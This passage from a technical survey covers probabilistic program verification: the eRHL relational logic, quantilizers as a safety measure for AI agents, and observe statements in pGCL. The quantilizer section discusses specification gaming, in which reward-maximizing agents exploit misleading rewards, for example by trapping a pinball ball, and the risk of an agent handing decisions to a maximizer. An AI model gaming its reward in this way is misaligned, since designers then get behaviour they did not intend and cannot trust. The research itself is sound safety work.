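Relating nearby numbers requires measuring how far apart two outputs are, as well as how often they differ. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues average a distance between the two outputs over a coupling in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (2017). The lowest average any coupling gives is the Kantorovich distance. If the distance between outputs is 0 when they are equal and 1 otherwise, the Kantorovich distance is total variation, a special case that *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019)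 also covers.

A more general logic, eRHL, followed from Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic*. Its pre- and postconditions are non-negative functions of a pair of states, like the expectations of pGCL but for two programs. The judgement

```
{f} C ~ D {g}
```

holds if, for every pair of starting states, some coupling of the outputs gives g an average of at most f. If g is 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they agree, f is an upper bound on total variation. If g is the numerical difference between two outputs, f is an upper bound on their Kantorovich distance.

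pRHL and apRHL fail to prove some simple true statements because their rules have to match up the random draws of the two programs. Randomized response is a well-known example. A person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and gives a random answer on tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3. The apRHL rules cannot derive this, because if both people get heads their answers always differ, and no finite ratio holds for that branch alone. Avanzini and colleagues average over both branches and get exactly ln 3.

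Their logic is complete for several of the measures above, provided that both programs terminate with probability 1. This means that it can prove every true bound on total variation, every true (ε, δ) bound, and every true bound on the Kantorovich distance when the distance between outputs has an upper limit. The reason is a theorem of Strassen's that replaces the search for a coupling with a condition on every event. A total variation bound of d, for instance, holds exactly when every set of actions M satisfies

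```
Pr[C's action is in M] + Pr[D's action is not in M]  ≤  1 + d
```

Each probability concerns only one program, so the proof can calculate them separately, much as in pGCL. An (ε, δ) bound has a similar form, except that the second probability is multiplied by e^ε and the right-hand side is e^ε + δ. For the unbounded four-worlds program and the ideal coin, taking M to be action 1 gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so d is 0. This calculation needs none of the intermediate programs in the pRHL proof, but it does require the probability of each action. Where that is impractical to calculate, a user can use the coupling rules instead, since any pRHL proof also works in eRHL. Termination needs a separate proof, because eRHL does not account for runs that never end.

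The logic can also handle an error that grows as a program runs. Avanzini and colleagues compare two programs that draw from n values, one with replacement and one without. After k draws, the total variation distance between their outputs is at most k(k − 1)/(2n). Earlier proofs needed a relational logic for the comparison and another method to bound the chance of a repeated value, but the eRHL proof uses a single invariant that bounds the error the remaining draws can add.

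*Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (2025) strengthened the completeness result to cover every postcondition with an upper limit, again for programs that terminate with probability 1. Other tools have since adopted the quantitative approach. In VCVio, a library for cryptographic proofs, the *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* treats exact couplings, approximate couplings and total variation as special cases of one logic. Approxis (2025) handles programs that pass functions to other functions, and *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes it as relational reasoning with stated approximation bounds. *Iris in Lean* (2026) cites a related logic for differential privacy that Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues published in June 2026.

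Avanzini and colleagues do not include KL divergence among the measures they characterize, although a 2013 extension of apRHL covers a family of divergences that includes it. For a finite set of actions, eRHL should be able to express it too. The KL divergence of Q from P is at most k exactly when, for every function f on the actions, the average of f under Q is at most k − 1 plus the average of e^f under P. Like the condition for total variation, this compares two averages that each depend on only one program. Privacy researchers often use Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence, because it gives tighter bounds when errors add up over many steps, as *Formalization of security* (2026) notes.

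## 2015–2018: quantilizers, and which implementation errors break their guarantee

For most randomized agents, a ratio bound limits how far the code can deviate from its specification. For a quantilizer, such a bound is also the safety guarantee, because it limits how far the agent can deviate from a base distribution that its designer trusts. Some implementation errors preserve this guarantee and others break it, and the size of an error does not reliably predict which.

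Jessica Taylor wrote the earliest post indexed under *Quantilization* on the discussion forum LessWrong in September 2015, a few months before the workshop paper. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's definition and theorems and extends them to other kinds of hidden cost.

### The cap on each action

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. A q-quantilizer starts with the action of highest estimated utility and works down, giving each action the probability D(a)/q for as long as the total stays within 1. The next action gets whatever probability is left, and the rest get 0. For four actions and q = 0.25, this gives:

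| Action | Utility | Base probability | Cap, D(a)/q | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected utility is 3, compared with 1.75 for the base distribution.

No action exceeds its cap. This is obvious for every action except the one at the cut-off, here action 2. That action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so their caps, which are their base probabilities divided by q, add up to at least 1. The leftover probability given to the cut-off action is therefore no more than its cap.

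The cost theorem follows because, if every action has a cost c(a) of at least 0, the quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a), which is at most the sum of D(a)·c(a)/q. The designer doesn't need to know the costs, only that 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost is acceptable.

A policy that exceeds even one cap loses this guarantee. Suppose it takes action a with more than 1/q times the base probability, and only action a has a cost. Then its expected cost is more than 1/q times the base's. If the base never takes action a, the base's expected cost is 0, while the policy's can be arbitrarily large. The policies with the guarantee are therefore exactly those that stay within every cap.

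Taylor also proved that no policy with the guarantee has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. If a policy gives a better action less probability than its cap allows while giving some probability to a worse action, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility. Repeating this until no such move is possible produces the quantilizer.

The best value of q depends on k, the largest expected hidden cost that the base distribution might have. Carey's guarantee for the quantilizer's true performance is its expected utility minus k/q. In the four-action example, the best guarantee comes from copying the base distribution if k is above 0.75, from q = 0.5 if k is between 0.25 and 0.75, and from q = 0.2 if k is between 0.05 and 0.25. If k is below 0.05, always taking action 4 is best. When k is exactly 0.25, every q from 0.2 to 0.5 gives the same guarantee.

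The guarantee limits how concentrated a policy can be, so the policy usually has to be random. In a continuous range of actions, each action has base probability 0, so any agent that settles on one action has no guarantee. Carey points out that this includes agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour.

### A guarantee that many programs can meet

Someone verifying a quantilizer can choose between two specifications. One is the exact distribution in the last column of the table. As with any exact specification, only programs with the same distribution refine it. The other is the set of all policies within the caps. This set is convex, because a mixture of two policies within the caps is also within them. For the four actions, it is exactly the set of distributions of this program:

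```
with probability 0.2    action := 1 ⊓ action := 2
with probability 0.6    action := 1 ⊓ action := 2 ⊓ action := 3
with probability 0.2    action := 1 ⊓ action := 2 ⊓ action := 4
```

Action 3 can have a probability of at most 0.6 and action 4 at most 0.2. The caps on actions 1 and 2 are above 1, so they have no effect. The quantilizer resolves each open choice in favour of the action with the highest utility.

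This looser specification has many refinements. The exact quantilizer gives two actions a probability of 1/5 each, which no program that uses a bounded number of fair random bits can produce. But a program can use four bits to give the actions probabilities of 0, 4/16, 9/16 and 3/16. This respects every cap and has an expected utility of 2.94 instead of 3. Under the looser specification, it also doesn't matter how a program breaks ties. Carey allows any order among actions with equal utility. Programs that order them differently may not refine each other, but they all respect the caps.

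The caps don't require the agent to be useful, however. A program that always takes action 1 satisfies them because that action's base probability is above q, but the program's expected utility is lower than the base distribution's. A designer can exclude such programs by adding a lower bound on expected utility, which pGCL can also express. A bound of 2.9 excludes this program and keeps the four-bit program, while a bound of 3 leaves only the exact quantilizer.

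One can prove that a terminating program respects the caps by showing that, for each action a, it takes some other action with probability at least 1 − D(a)/q. A designer can also allow for a known ratio error by raising q. For example, if a sampler's probabilities are never more than 1.04 times what they should be, running it with q = 0.26 keeps every action within four times its base probability.

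### Best-of-N sampling

Calculating every cap is impractical when an agent chooses among a vast number of actions. Best-of-N sampling avoids this by drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest estimated utility. It meets the guarantee with q = 1/N because the program can take action a only if at least one of the N draws is a. Each draw is a with probability D(a), so the probability of drawing a at least once is at most N·D(a).

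Best-of-N refines the guarantee but differs from the quantilizer. With N = 4, it takes the four actions in the table with probabilities of about 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19, for an expected utility of 2.71. When no single action has much base probability, the best of ten draws is on average at about the 91st percentile of the base distribution, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th. A larger sample narrows the gap. For example, a program can draw 100 actions and choose uniformly among the best 25. Each draw has at most a 1/25 chance of being chosen, and the average number of draws equal to a is 100·D(a), so the probability of taking a is at most 4·D(a). This meets the guarantee for q = 0.25 exactly, even with a finite sample.

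The derivation of the cap for best-of-N doesn't use the utilities, so the cap holds even if a bug reverses the ranking and the agent takes the worst of the N actions. It also holds if an adversary picks from the N draws after seeing them, so the proof can treat the choice among them as demonic. A designer can therefore leave a large, complicated utility estimator unverified, as long as it can't change the draws or act on the outside world while comparing them. The draws needn't be independent. If a faulty random source makes all N identical, the program follows the base distribution, which is less useful but no more harmful.

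The proof depends on the number of draws. If the estimator can reject a whole batch and trigger another, up to m batches in all, the limit rises from N times the base probability to m·N times.

A different design draws actions until one has a utility above a threshold. If the actions above the threshold have total base probability p, the program chooses each of them with probability D(a)/p. A threshold that lets through exactly the top quarter gives a factor of 4, but one that lets through only action 4 in the table gives a factor of 20. So this design depends on an accurate threshold, which the program will usually have to estimate. If the program also stops after N draws and takes the last one, the best-of-N argument applies again, and the factor is at most N even if the threshold is inaccurate.

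### Errors that break the guarantee

Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and a cost of one million. It adds 1 to the base distribution's expected cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 takes it with probability at most four in a million, so the action adds at most 4 to the quantilizer's expected cost.

Suppose a proof shows the code is within total variation distance 0.01 of the quantilizer. The code could still take the action with a probability 0.01 higher than it should, which would add 10,000 to the expected cost. A ratio bound of 0.01 would limit the action's contribution to the expected cost to about 4.04. An (ε, δ) bound also works, but keeping the extra expected cost from δ below 1 requires a δ below one in a million.

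Limiting KL divergence from the base distribution is also a poor substitute for the cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 has a KL divergence of at most ln 4 from its base, but other policies within that limit can take the rare action with a probability of about 0.13, adding about 130,000 to the expected cost. An agent that is only penalized for its average divergence from human behaviour therefore doesn't have the quantilizer's guarantee.

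Errors in the base distribution can be worse than errors in the final sampler. Suppose the program uses a learned approximation of the base distribution that is within total variation 0.01 of the real one. The approximation may give the rare action a probability of about 0.01, and the quantilizer may multiply this by 4, so the action could add about 40,000.

In the table, c is the base distribution's expected cost, C is the largest cost of any action and d is a total variation distance. The limits follow from the caps and the cost inequalities for each distance.

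| Error | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wrong utilities, or a different rule for ties | c/q |
| Final probabilities too high by a factor of up to e^ε | e^ε·c/q |
| A threshold that accepts only a fraction p of the base distribution | c/p |
| A final distribution within d of the quantilizer's | c/q + C·d |
| A learned base distribution within d of the real one | (c + C·d)/q |

Testing can catch a large error of this kind, but it can't easily confirm the guarantee. If a program took the rare action once in 100 decisions, a tester would probably see the fault within a few hundred runs. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is at most four in a million, the tester would need about 750,000 runs in which the action never occurred. The tester would also have to recognize the action as harmful, but a quantilizer is meant to protect against harms that the designer has not identified.

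### Repeated decisions

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In a single decision, a quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T decisions, these factors multiply, so a series of actions can be up to q^(−T) times as likely as under the base distribution.

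This does no harm if the costs of the decisions simply add up and no decision affects a later one, because each expected cost, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times its base value. It becomes a problem when harm depends on a combination of actions. On a ladder with ten rungs, for example, the action "climb" might take the agent up one rung, or keep it at the top, while any other action returns it to the ground. If the base distribution climbs with probability 0.1 each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 may climb with probability 0.4. After at least ten decisions, the agent is at the top only if its last ten actions were all climbs. The probability of this is one in ten billion under the base distribution and about one in ten thousand under the quantilizer, which is about a million (4^10) times as high.

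Running many copies of one agent can cause the same problem. If ten copies share a random seed, they may all take the previous example's rare action at once, with probability four in a million. Ten independent draws from the base distribution would almost never all produce that action. Each copy's distribution is correct, so a proof about a single copy would not reveal the problem.

One remedy is to treat a whole plan or policy as a single action and quantilize once, so that the factor of 1/q applies to the complete history. But this leaves much less room for improvement at each step. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately would need q to be about 0.87 each time to keep the total factor at 4.

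*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) handles sequences more flexibly. The setting is a finite Markov decision process with known dynamics, a reward for each state, and a discount that gives later states less weight. A reference policy σ replaces the base distribution. Averages under a policy π weight each state s by Zπ(s), the share of discounted time π spends there. Each state may also carry a hidden penalty of at least 0, and the penalties are assumed only to average at most 1 under σ. The quantilal policy maximizes the worst-case value of average reward minus η times average penalty, where the designer chooses η.

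In the worst case, the penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has increased by the largest factor. The guaranteed value of π is therefore

```
(average reward under π)  −  η · (largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) over all states s)
```

On the ladder, the penalty in this formula for quantilizing separately at each step is about a million times η. A quantilal policy climbs more often than σ only where the extra reward exceeds this penalty.

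Kosoy finds this policy with a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of discounted time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Some constraints make the shares consistent with the dynamics, and another forbids states that σ never reaches. For each state, a further constraint limits the value to at most the average reward minus η times that state's ratio. The probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share divided by the state's total share.

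The algorithm runs in polynomial time. If all the inputs are fractions, the action probabilities in the resulting policy are also fractions, so a program can sample from it exactly, using fair bits and a retry loop like the four-worlds agent's. With an inexact sampler, the guarantee can weaken quickly. If the code has a ratio error of 0.01 at each decision, a state that the agent first reaches after 1,000 decisions could be up to about 22,000 times as likely as intended.

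### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the designer has good reason to trust the base distribution. One objection to using a model of a human as the base is that an accurate model of a particular person may predict a single action with near certainty. If the base gives that action probability 0.99, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 must still take it with probability at least 0.96. The quantilizer is then safe but hardly better than the person. The designer could model a varied group of people, ask the person to randomize, or quantilize over long plans, which vary more than single actions do.

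The cap also applies to good outcomes, which is a harder problem. If only one human attempt in a million achieves some goal, an agent that achieves it half the time needs a q of at most two in a million. The limit on its expected cost is then at least 500,000 times the base distribution's expected cost. Quantilization therefore suits tasks that people sometimes do well rather than tasks far beyond them. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

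Another objection is that any agent that aims for good results instead of the best ones might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. Under the cap, if a person would do this with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do it with probability at most four in a million. But the argument fails if the designer generates the base distribution mechanically, for example by drawing uniformly from a list of possible plans. A dangerous plan that appears on the list in a thousand slightly different versions then gets a thousand times the probability of a single entry.

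Some people have asked, for example on LessWrong in 2023, why a quantilizer doesn't exclude the highest-ranked actions, whose estimated utility is most suspect. Excluding them doesn't help if the designer knows only the base distribution's expected cost. In the four-action example, an agent that never takes action 4 can give action 3 a probability of 0.6 and action 2 a probability of 0.4. Its expected utility falls from 3 to 2.6, but the largest ratio is still 4, so its expected cost could still be four times the base distribution's if all the hidden cost lies in action 3. Excluding the top actions makes sense only if the designer also has reason to think that hidden costs increase with estimated utility.

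In practice, an agent has to learn the base distribution from examples. Carey identifies two resulting sources of error: the program has only samples from the base distribution, and it only approximates the quantilizer. Having only samples is less serious. As the derivation for 100 draws shows, choosing at random from the best quarter of a sample respects the caps on average over all the samples the program might have received, but not for every particular sample. If a one-in-a-million disaster is among the best 25 of 100 examples, an agent that keeps reusing those examples will repeat it in about one decision out of 25.

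The approximation is more dangerous, because a neural network trained on the examples can produce actions that no human would take. Standard training does little to discourage this. It rewards the network for giving high probability to the actions in the examples, so a network that moves 0.01 of its probability to a disastrous action loses only about 0.01 in its average log-probability score. Replacing random draws with averages can cause the same problem. In one of Carey's tasks, which used a simulated hopping robot, networks predicted each joint's movement as −1, 0 or 1, and the agent used the average prediction instead of drawing one of the three. If people chose −1 half the time and 1 the other half, this agent would choose 0, which has base probability 0 and so isn't covered by the guarantee.

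### Hidden benefits

The cost theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which means that the utility function includes every benefit of an action. Suppose that actions 1, 2 and 3 in the example each have a hidden benefit of 1 and action 4 has a hidden cost of 19. These effects cancel under the base distribution, so its average performance does not reveal the problem. The quantilizer takes action 4 four times as often, so its average hidden effect is a loss of 3.

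Carey proves that this is the worst possible case. If no action has a hidden benefit above b, and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q + b·(1 − q)/q. For q = 0.25, each unit of b adds 3 to this bound. Designers can avoid the extra term if they can measure harm separately from benefit, because harm alone is never negative. In the example, the base distribution's expected harm is 0.95 and the quantilizer's is 3.8, exactly four times as much. But designers often see only the net result.

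Quantilization is the best strategy in Carey's analysis when hidden losses have no limit but hidden benefits do. If losses have a limit and benefits don't, either maximizing the stated utility or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee, and every other policy can perform arbitrarily badly. In that case, even a small implementation error removes the guarantee. For example, an imitator whose random bits are slightly biased has no guarantee because it doesn't follow the base distribution exactly.

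Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. One rewarded a car for staying far to the right instead of reaching its goal, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball, a strategy the designer didn't want. Quantilizers trained on human play outperformed the reward maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The cost theorem applied only to pinball, because it was the only task in which the hidden effects were never positive.

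## 2014–2018: observations and posteriors inside the program language

A Thompson sampler must condition its prior on observations, but the original pGCL has no statement for this. The four-worlds program conditions by hand, using a retry loop. A proof about that loop can show that action 1 has probability 2/3, but someone must first work out the posterior to know that 2/3 is correct. Programming languages for Bayesian statistics avoid this step with a statement called observe. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015) added observe to pGCL, and the same six researchers published a journal version in 2018 with Federico Olmedo as first author.

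### The observe statement

With observe, the specification of the four-worlds agent follows the designer's own description:

```
b1 := 0 [1/2] b1 := 1
b2 := 0 [1/2] b2 := 1
world := 2*b1 + b2
observe world ≠ 3
if world ≤ 1 then action := 1 else action := 2
```

Gretz compares the `observe` statement to a filter that lets through only the runs satisfying its condition. An ordinary assertion also stops runs that violate it, but `observe` rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to 1.

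The new rule is that wp(observe G, f) equals f where G is true and 0 where G is false. This makes wp(C, f) the average of f with every failed run counted as 0. The conditional pre-expectation divides that by the probability of not failing:

```
cwp(C, f)  =  wp(C, f) / wlp(C, 1)
```

For a program that always terminates, wlp(C, 1) is the probability that a run passes every observation. In the four-worlds program, the probability that a run passes and takes action 1 is 1/2, and the probability that it passes is 3/4. The probability of action 1 given that the run passes is therefore 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

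The division must come after the calculation reaches the start of the program. Suppose we divided separately for each value of the first bit, b1. If b1 is 0, every run passes and takes action 1. If b1 is 1, only world 2 passes, and the agent takes action 2. Averaging the two conditional probabilities of action 1, which are 1 and 0, gives 1/2, the same answer as without the evidence. Jansen and colleagues avoid this mistake by carrying the numerator and denominator back through the program as a pair. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (2024) applies the same ratio to programs that pass functions to other functions.

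Another method, hoisting, removes the observations by applying Bayes' rule to the program text. If a choice runs its first branch with probability p, and the first and second branches pass all later observations with probabilities h₁ and h₂, hoisting changes p to p·h₁/(p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₂). In the four-worlds program, b1 becomes 0 with probability 2/3. The second bit stays fair if b1 is 0 and is always 0 if b1 is 1. The new program never fails, but it needs a coin with probability 2/3, which fair bits can produce only through another loop. Hoisting also requires the passing probability from every state, and calculating those probabilities amounts to exact Bayesian inference, which is often infeasible for large models.

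### Why the denominator counts endless runs

The transformer wlp, for weakest liberal pre-expectation, follows the rules of wp except that an endless run counts as 1 instead of 0. For a loop, this means taking the greatest solution of the loop equation instead of the least. So wlp(C, 1) is the probability that a run never violates an observation, whether it stops or runs forever.

Jansen and colleagues compare this choice with the alternatives on a program that is in effect a faulty four-worlds agent. With probability 1/2 the program hangs. Otherwise it draws two fair bits, observes that they are not both 1, and acts. A run takes action 1 with probability 1/4 and violates the observation with probability 1/8, so the conditional probability of action 1 is 1/4 divided by 7/8, or 2/7. The conditional probability is 1/7 for action 2 and 4/7 for hanging.

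The earlier language R2 divides by wp(C, 1) instead, which leaves endless runs out of the denominator. This gives 2/3 for both the faulty agent and the correct one, so the result does not reveal the fault. The two definitions agree for programs that terminate with probability 1. Using wlp has the advantage of changing nothing in programs without observations, because their denominator is always 1.

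Real inference software can make the same omission. *Weakest Preexpectation Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Szymczak and Katoen, 2020) gives an example in the language WebPPL. A function returns 0 if a fair coin flip gives heads, and otherwise calls itself three times and returns 1 plus the sum of the results. It returns 0 with probability 1/2 and runs forever with probability about 0.38. WebPPL's exact inference, with a limit on the number of executions, reported a probability of over 0.8 for the result 0 and printed no warning. That matches 0.5/0.62, the probability of returning 0 among only the runs that terminate.

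If every run violates some observation, the ratio is 0/0 and the program has no meaning. Likewise, an agent has no posterior when its history had probability 0 under its prior, so the designer has to specify separately what the agent should do.

### Replacing an observation with a restart

Any program C with observations and no demonic choice can become an ordinary pGCL program that starts again after a failure:

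```
save the values of all variables
repeat
    restore the saved values
    failed := false
    run C, but where an observation fails, set failed := true
until failed is false
```

In the original program a failed run stops at once, but in the transformed program it continues to the end of C and could enter an endless loop on the way. The transformation therefore makes C skip its remaining loops once "failed" is true.

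To see why the meaning stays the same, let a be wp(C, f) and let v be the probability that a run of C violates an observation. Each attempt starts from the same state, so the value X of the new program satisfies X = a + v·X. If v is below 1, the least solution is a/(1 − v), which equals cwp(C, f) because 1 − v is wlp(C, 1). For the four-worlds agent, the equation is x = 1/2 + x/4, the same as for the hand-written retry loop. If v is 1, the restarted program runs forever and has value 0, while the original has no defined value.

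The transformation also works backwards when the passes of a loop are independent. One pass followed by an observation can then replace the loop, and the proof no longer needs an invariant. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias p. The program flips the coin twice and starts again if the results match. The results (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability p(1 − p), so the first flip of an accepted pair is fair. An agent can use this to get fair bits from a biased source, as long as the flips are independent and the bias is constant.

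Restoring variables doesn't undo the agent's actions in the world. The restart is safe in the four-worlds program because the agent acts only after a successful draw. An agent that sent messages or moved during a failed attempt would violate its specification.

The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability of passing, or 4/3 for the four-worlds agent. It grows quickly with the amount of evidence. If an agent has made 40 observations, each with probability 1/2 given the ones before, one draw from the posterior takes about a trillion attempts.

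*How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that calculates the exact expected number of steps needed to draw a sample consistent with the evidence in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of random variables and their dependencies. The tool turns the network and its evidence into a restart loop and needs no invariants from the user, because the passes are independent. In one network with three variables and an adjustable probability a, the expected number of steps stays below 18 for a between 0.08 and 0.78 but rises to 300 as a approaches 1. For some real networks it exceeded 10^18. Exact inference was a workable alternative for those networks, despite its poor worst-case complexity. Other agents use approximate posteriors. Later verified compilers still used the restart loop to turn programs with observations into samplers.

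### Observations and open choices

The conditional transformer covers only programs without demonic choice. Jansen and colleagues prove that no extension of the usual kind can cover the rest, using this program, where ε is a small positive number:

```
x := 1   [1/2]   ( x := 2   ⊓   (observe false  [1/2]  x := 2 + ε) )
```

The demonic choice should make the conditional average of x as low as possible. On its own, "x := 2" gives 2. The other option gives 2 + ε, because half its runs fail and the rest end with 2 + ε. A rule that works from the parts to the whole must therefore choose "x := 2", which gives the complete program an average of 3/2.

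But the other option gives a lower average in context. It leaves x = 1 with probability 1/2 and x = 2 + ε with probability 1/4, so the conditional average is (1/2 + (2 + ε)/4)/(3/4), or (4 + ε)/3. With ε = 0.1 this is about 1.37. Discarding half the runs in the branch with high values gives more weight to the branch where x is 1, which lowers the average by more than the extra ε raises it.

The theorem assumes that a transformer computes the meaning of each compound program from the meanings of its parts and that it resolves a demonic choice by keeping the meaning of one option. Those meanings can be richer than single numbers, such as a numerator paired with a denominator, but the theorem still applies if the transformer has to discard one option before it accounts for the rest of the program.

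This problem arises for a Bayesian agent whenever its specification leaves open something that affects the evidence. Suppose the four-worlds agent rules out world 3 because it receives a signal that always arrives in worlds 0 and 1 and never in world 3. In world 2, the specification leaves open whether the signal always arrives or arrives half the time. Once the signal has arrived in world 2, the agent takes action 2 under either option, so the two options give the same result within that branch. But for the whole program, the probability of action 1 is 2/3 if the signal always arrives in world 2 and (1/2)/(5/8), or 4/5, if it arrives half the time.

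So a designer can't replace one part of such a specification with another just because both have the same conditional distribution. Being able to make such replacements was the main reason to use refinement on large systems. They are still sound when every open choice comes after the last observation, as with a planner's rule for breaking ties. The choice then can't change the denominator of the conditional probability, so minimizing the numerator with the ordinary rules gives the worst case.

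### Later repairs

Despite the theorem, one can still find the worst case for a complete program. Putting a restart loop around the paper's example gives an ordinary pGCL program whose value satisfies x = min(3/2, 1 + ε/4 + x/4). For small ε the solution is (4 + ε)/3, which is the correct value. A method from 2014 does the same for Markov decision processes by redirecting failed runs to the initial state. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* that the added loops cause difficulties for the standard numerical algorithms.

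Their own method asks only whether the conditional probability can exceed a given threshold λ. This is so exactly when some scheduler makes the following quantity positive:

```
Pr(the run passes and has the property)  −  λ · Pr(the run passes)
```

The quotient has become an ordinary average. A passing run counts as 1 − λ if it has the property and −λ if it doesn't, and a failed run counts as 0. To check whether the agent with the unreliable signal can take action 1 with probability above 0.67, we set λ to 0.67, so action 1 counts as 0.33 and action 2 as −0.67. In world 2 the options are worth −0.67 and −0.335, so they no longer look identical, and the larger value, −0.335, gives the right choice for the whole program. The total is 0.165 − 0.084, which is positive, so the specification allows a probability above 0.67.

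This method suits agents whose specifications consist of fixed bounds, because each bound needs only one such calculation. The calculation takes linear time in a model without cycles, and a search over λ finds the exact worst case. Češka and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over restarting. The method doesn't extend as efficiently to rewards that build up during a run, because deciding whether their conditional average meets a threshold is PSPACE-complete even without cycles.

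A different repair keeps all the options until the end. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) describes a language of the same name in which the meaning of a program is a convex set of distributions whose totals may be less than 1. The missing probability is that of failed runs. These sets combine correctly when programs are combined, and the distributions are rescaled to total 1 only for the complete program.

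Gürtler and Kaminski also show that no simple rule of thumb can replace the full calculation. In their example, half of a program's runs return true with probability 0.75. In the other half, an open choice leads to one of two branches. The first passes its observation with probability 0.5 and then returns true with probability 0.5. In the second, both probabilities are 0.05. The second branch gives the higher overall probability of true, about 0.717 against 0.667, even though it rarely returns true itself, because 95% of its runs fail the observation and are discarded. If 0.75 becomes 0.55, the first branch gives the higher probability.

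One application is a plane that must judge whether a vehicle has left the runway. The vehicle may move slowly or fast at each step, and the sensor is imprecise. Given readings that place the vehicle before, on and beyond the runway, noDice computes that the probability it is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, whatever strategy the vehicle follows. The language allows only bounded numbers and programs without loops. noDice was faster than the model checker Storm on a runway problem with 45 positions, taking 1.5 seconds against 8.7, but much slower on one communication protocol, taking nearly four minutes against a third of a second.

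*Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) gives `observe` a different meaning, closer to what happens when an agent operates. The program reads a hidden variable, gets each value with its current probability, and updates the agent's beliefs. No run fails, so there is nothing to rescale. In the four-worlds example, the agent learns with probability 3/4 that it is not in world 3 and with probability 1/4 that it is, and the program must specify what to do in both cases.

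### Observations with probability zero

Szymczak and Katoen extend the transformers to continuous parameters, such as Thompson's failure rates, by replacing the weighted average for a random choice with an integral. If the data are still discrete, nothing else changes. Suppose two treatments have independent success rates, r₁ and r₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and treatment 1 has succeeded in its only trial. The observation passes with probability r₁, and treatment 1 is better with probability r₁, so

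```
numerator:      ∫ r₁ · r₁ dr₁  =  1/3
denominator:    ∫ r₁ dr₁       =  1/2
```

and treatment 1 is better with probability 2/3, as Thompson's box of ball bearings also had it.

Continuous measurements are harder to condition on. If an agent's thermometer can show any real number, each exact reading has probability 0, so the ratio becomes 0/0 and a restart loop would never end. Accepting readings within a small distance δ and letting δ shrink may not determine a unique posterior. For two uniform draws x and y, the condition that x equals y can be the limit of |x − y| < δ or of |x/y − 1| < δ. The average of x tends to 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. The designer must therefore specify how the measurement works as well as the condition.

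Many languages do this with a statement called score, which multiplies the weight of the current run by a number. The program scores each run by the probability density of the actual reading. For instance, suppose two equally likely hypotheses predict readings of 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A reading of 0.3 gives them weights of about 0.956 and 0.783, up to a common factor, so the posterior probability of the first is about 0.55.

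Szymczak and Katoen define wp(score(e), f) as e·f, for 0 < e ≤ 1. In that range, score(e) has the same effect as flipping a coin that lands heads with probability e and observing heads, so restarting works again. They also prove that their transformer agrees with a separate definition based on individual runs.

Endless runs remain a problem because they can make the posterior depend on the units of measurement. Changing the units of a density multiplies all the scores by the same constant, which should make no difference. Suppose an agent hangs with probability 1/2 and otherwise scores its run by s and acts. The liberal denominator is 1/2 + s/2, so the conditional probability of acting is s/(1 + s). This is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/11 for s = 0.1. An agent that conditions on continuous data therefore needs a proof of termination before its posterior has a clear meaning.

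Other researchers reworked the underlying mathematics. In 2017, Chung-chieh Shan and Norman Ramsey automated disintegration, which takes a program that describes a measurement and derives a conditional distribution for each possible reading. Sam Staton's s-finite kernels, published that year, give a meaning to programs with unlimited scores and justify reordering statements that don't depend on each other. Quasi-Borel spaces, also from 2017, extend this to programs that draw random functions, which standard measure theory cannot handle. Reynald Affeldt, Cyril Cohen and Ayumu Saito formalized the s-finite semantics in Coq in 2023, and Michikazu Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Tetsuya Sato formalized quasi-Borel spaces in Isabelle.

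## 2002–2025: samplers verified down to coin flips

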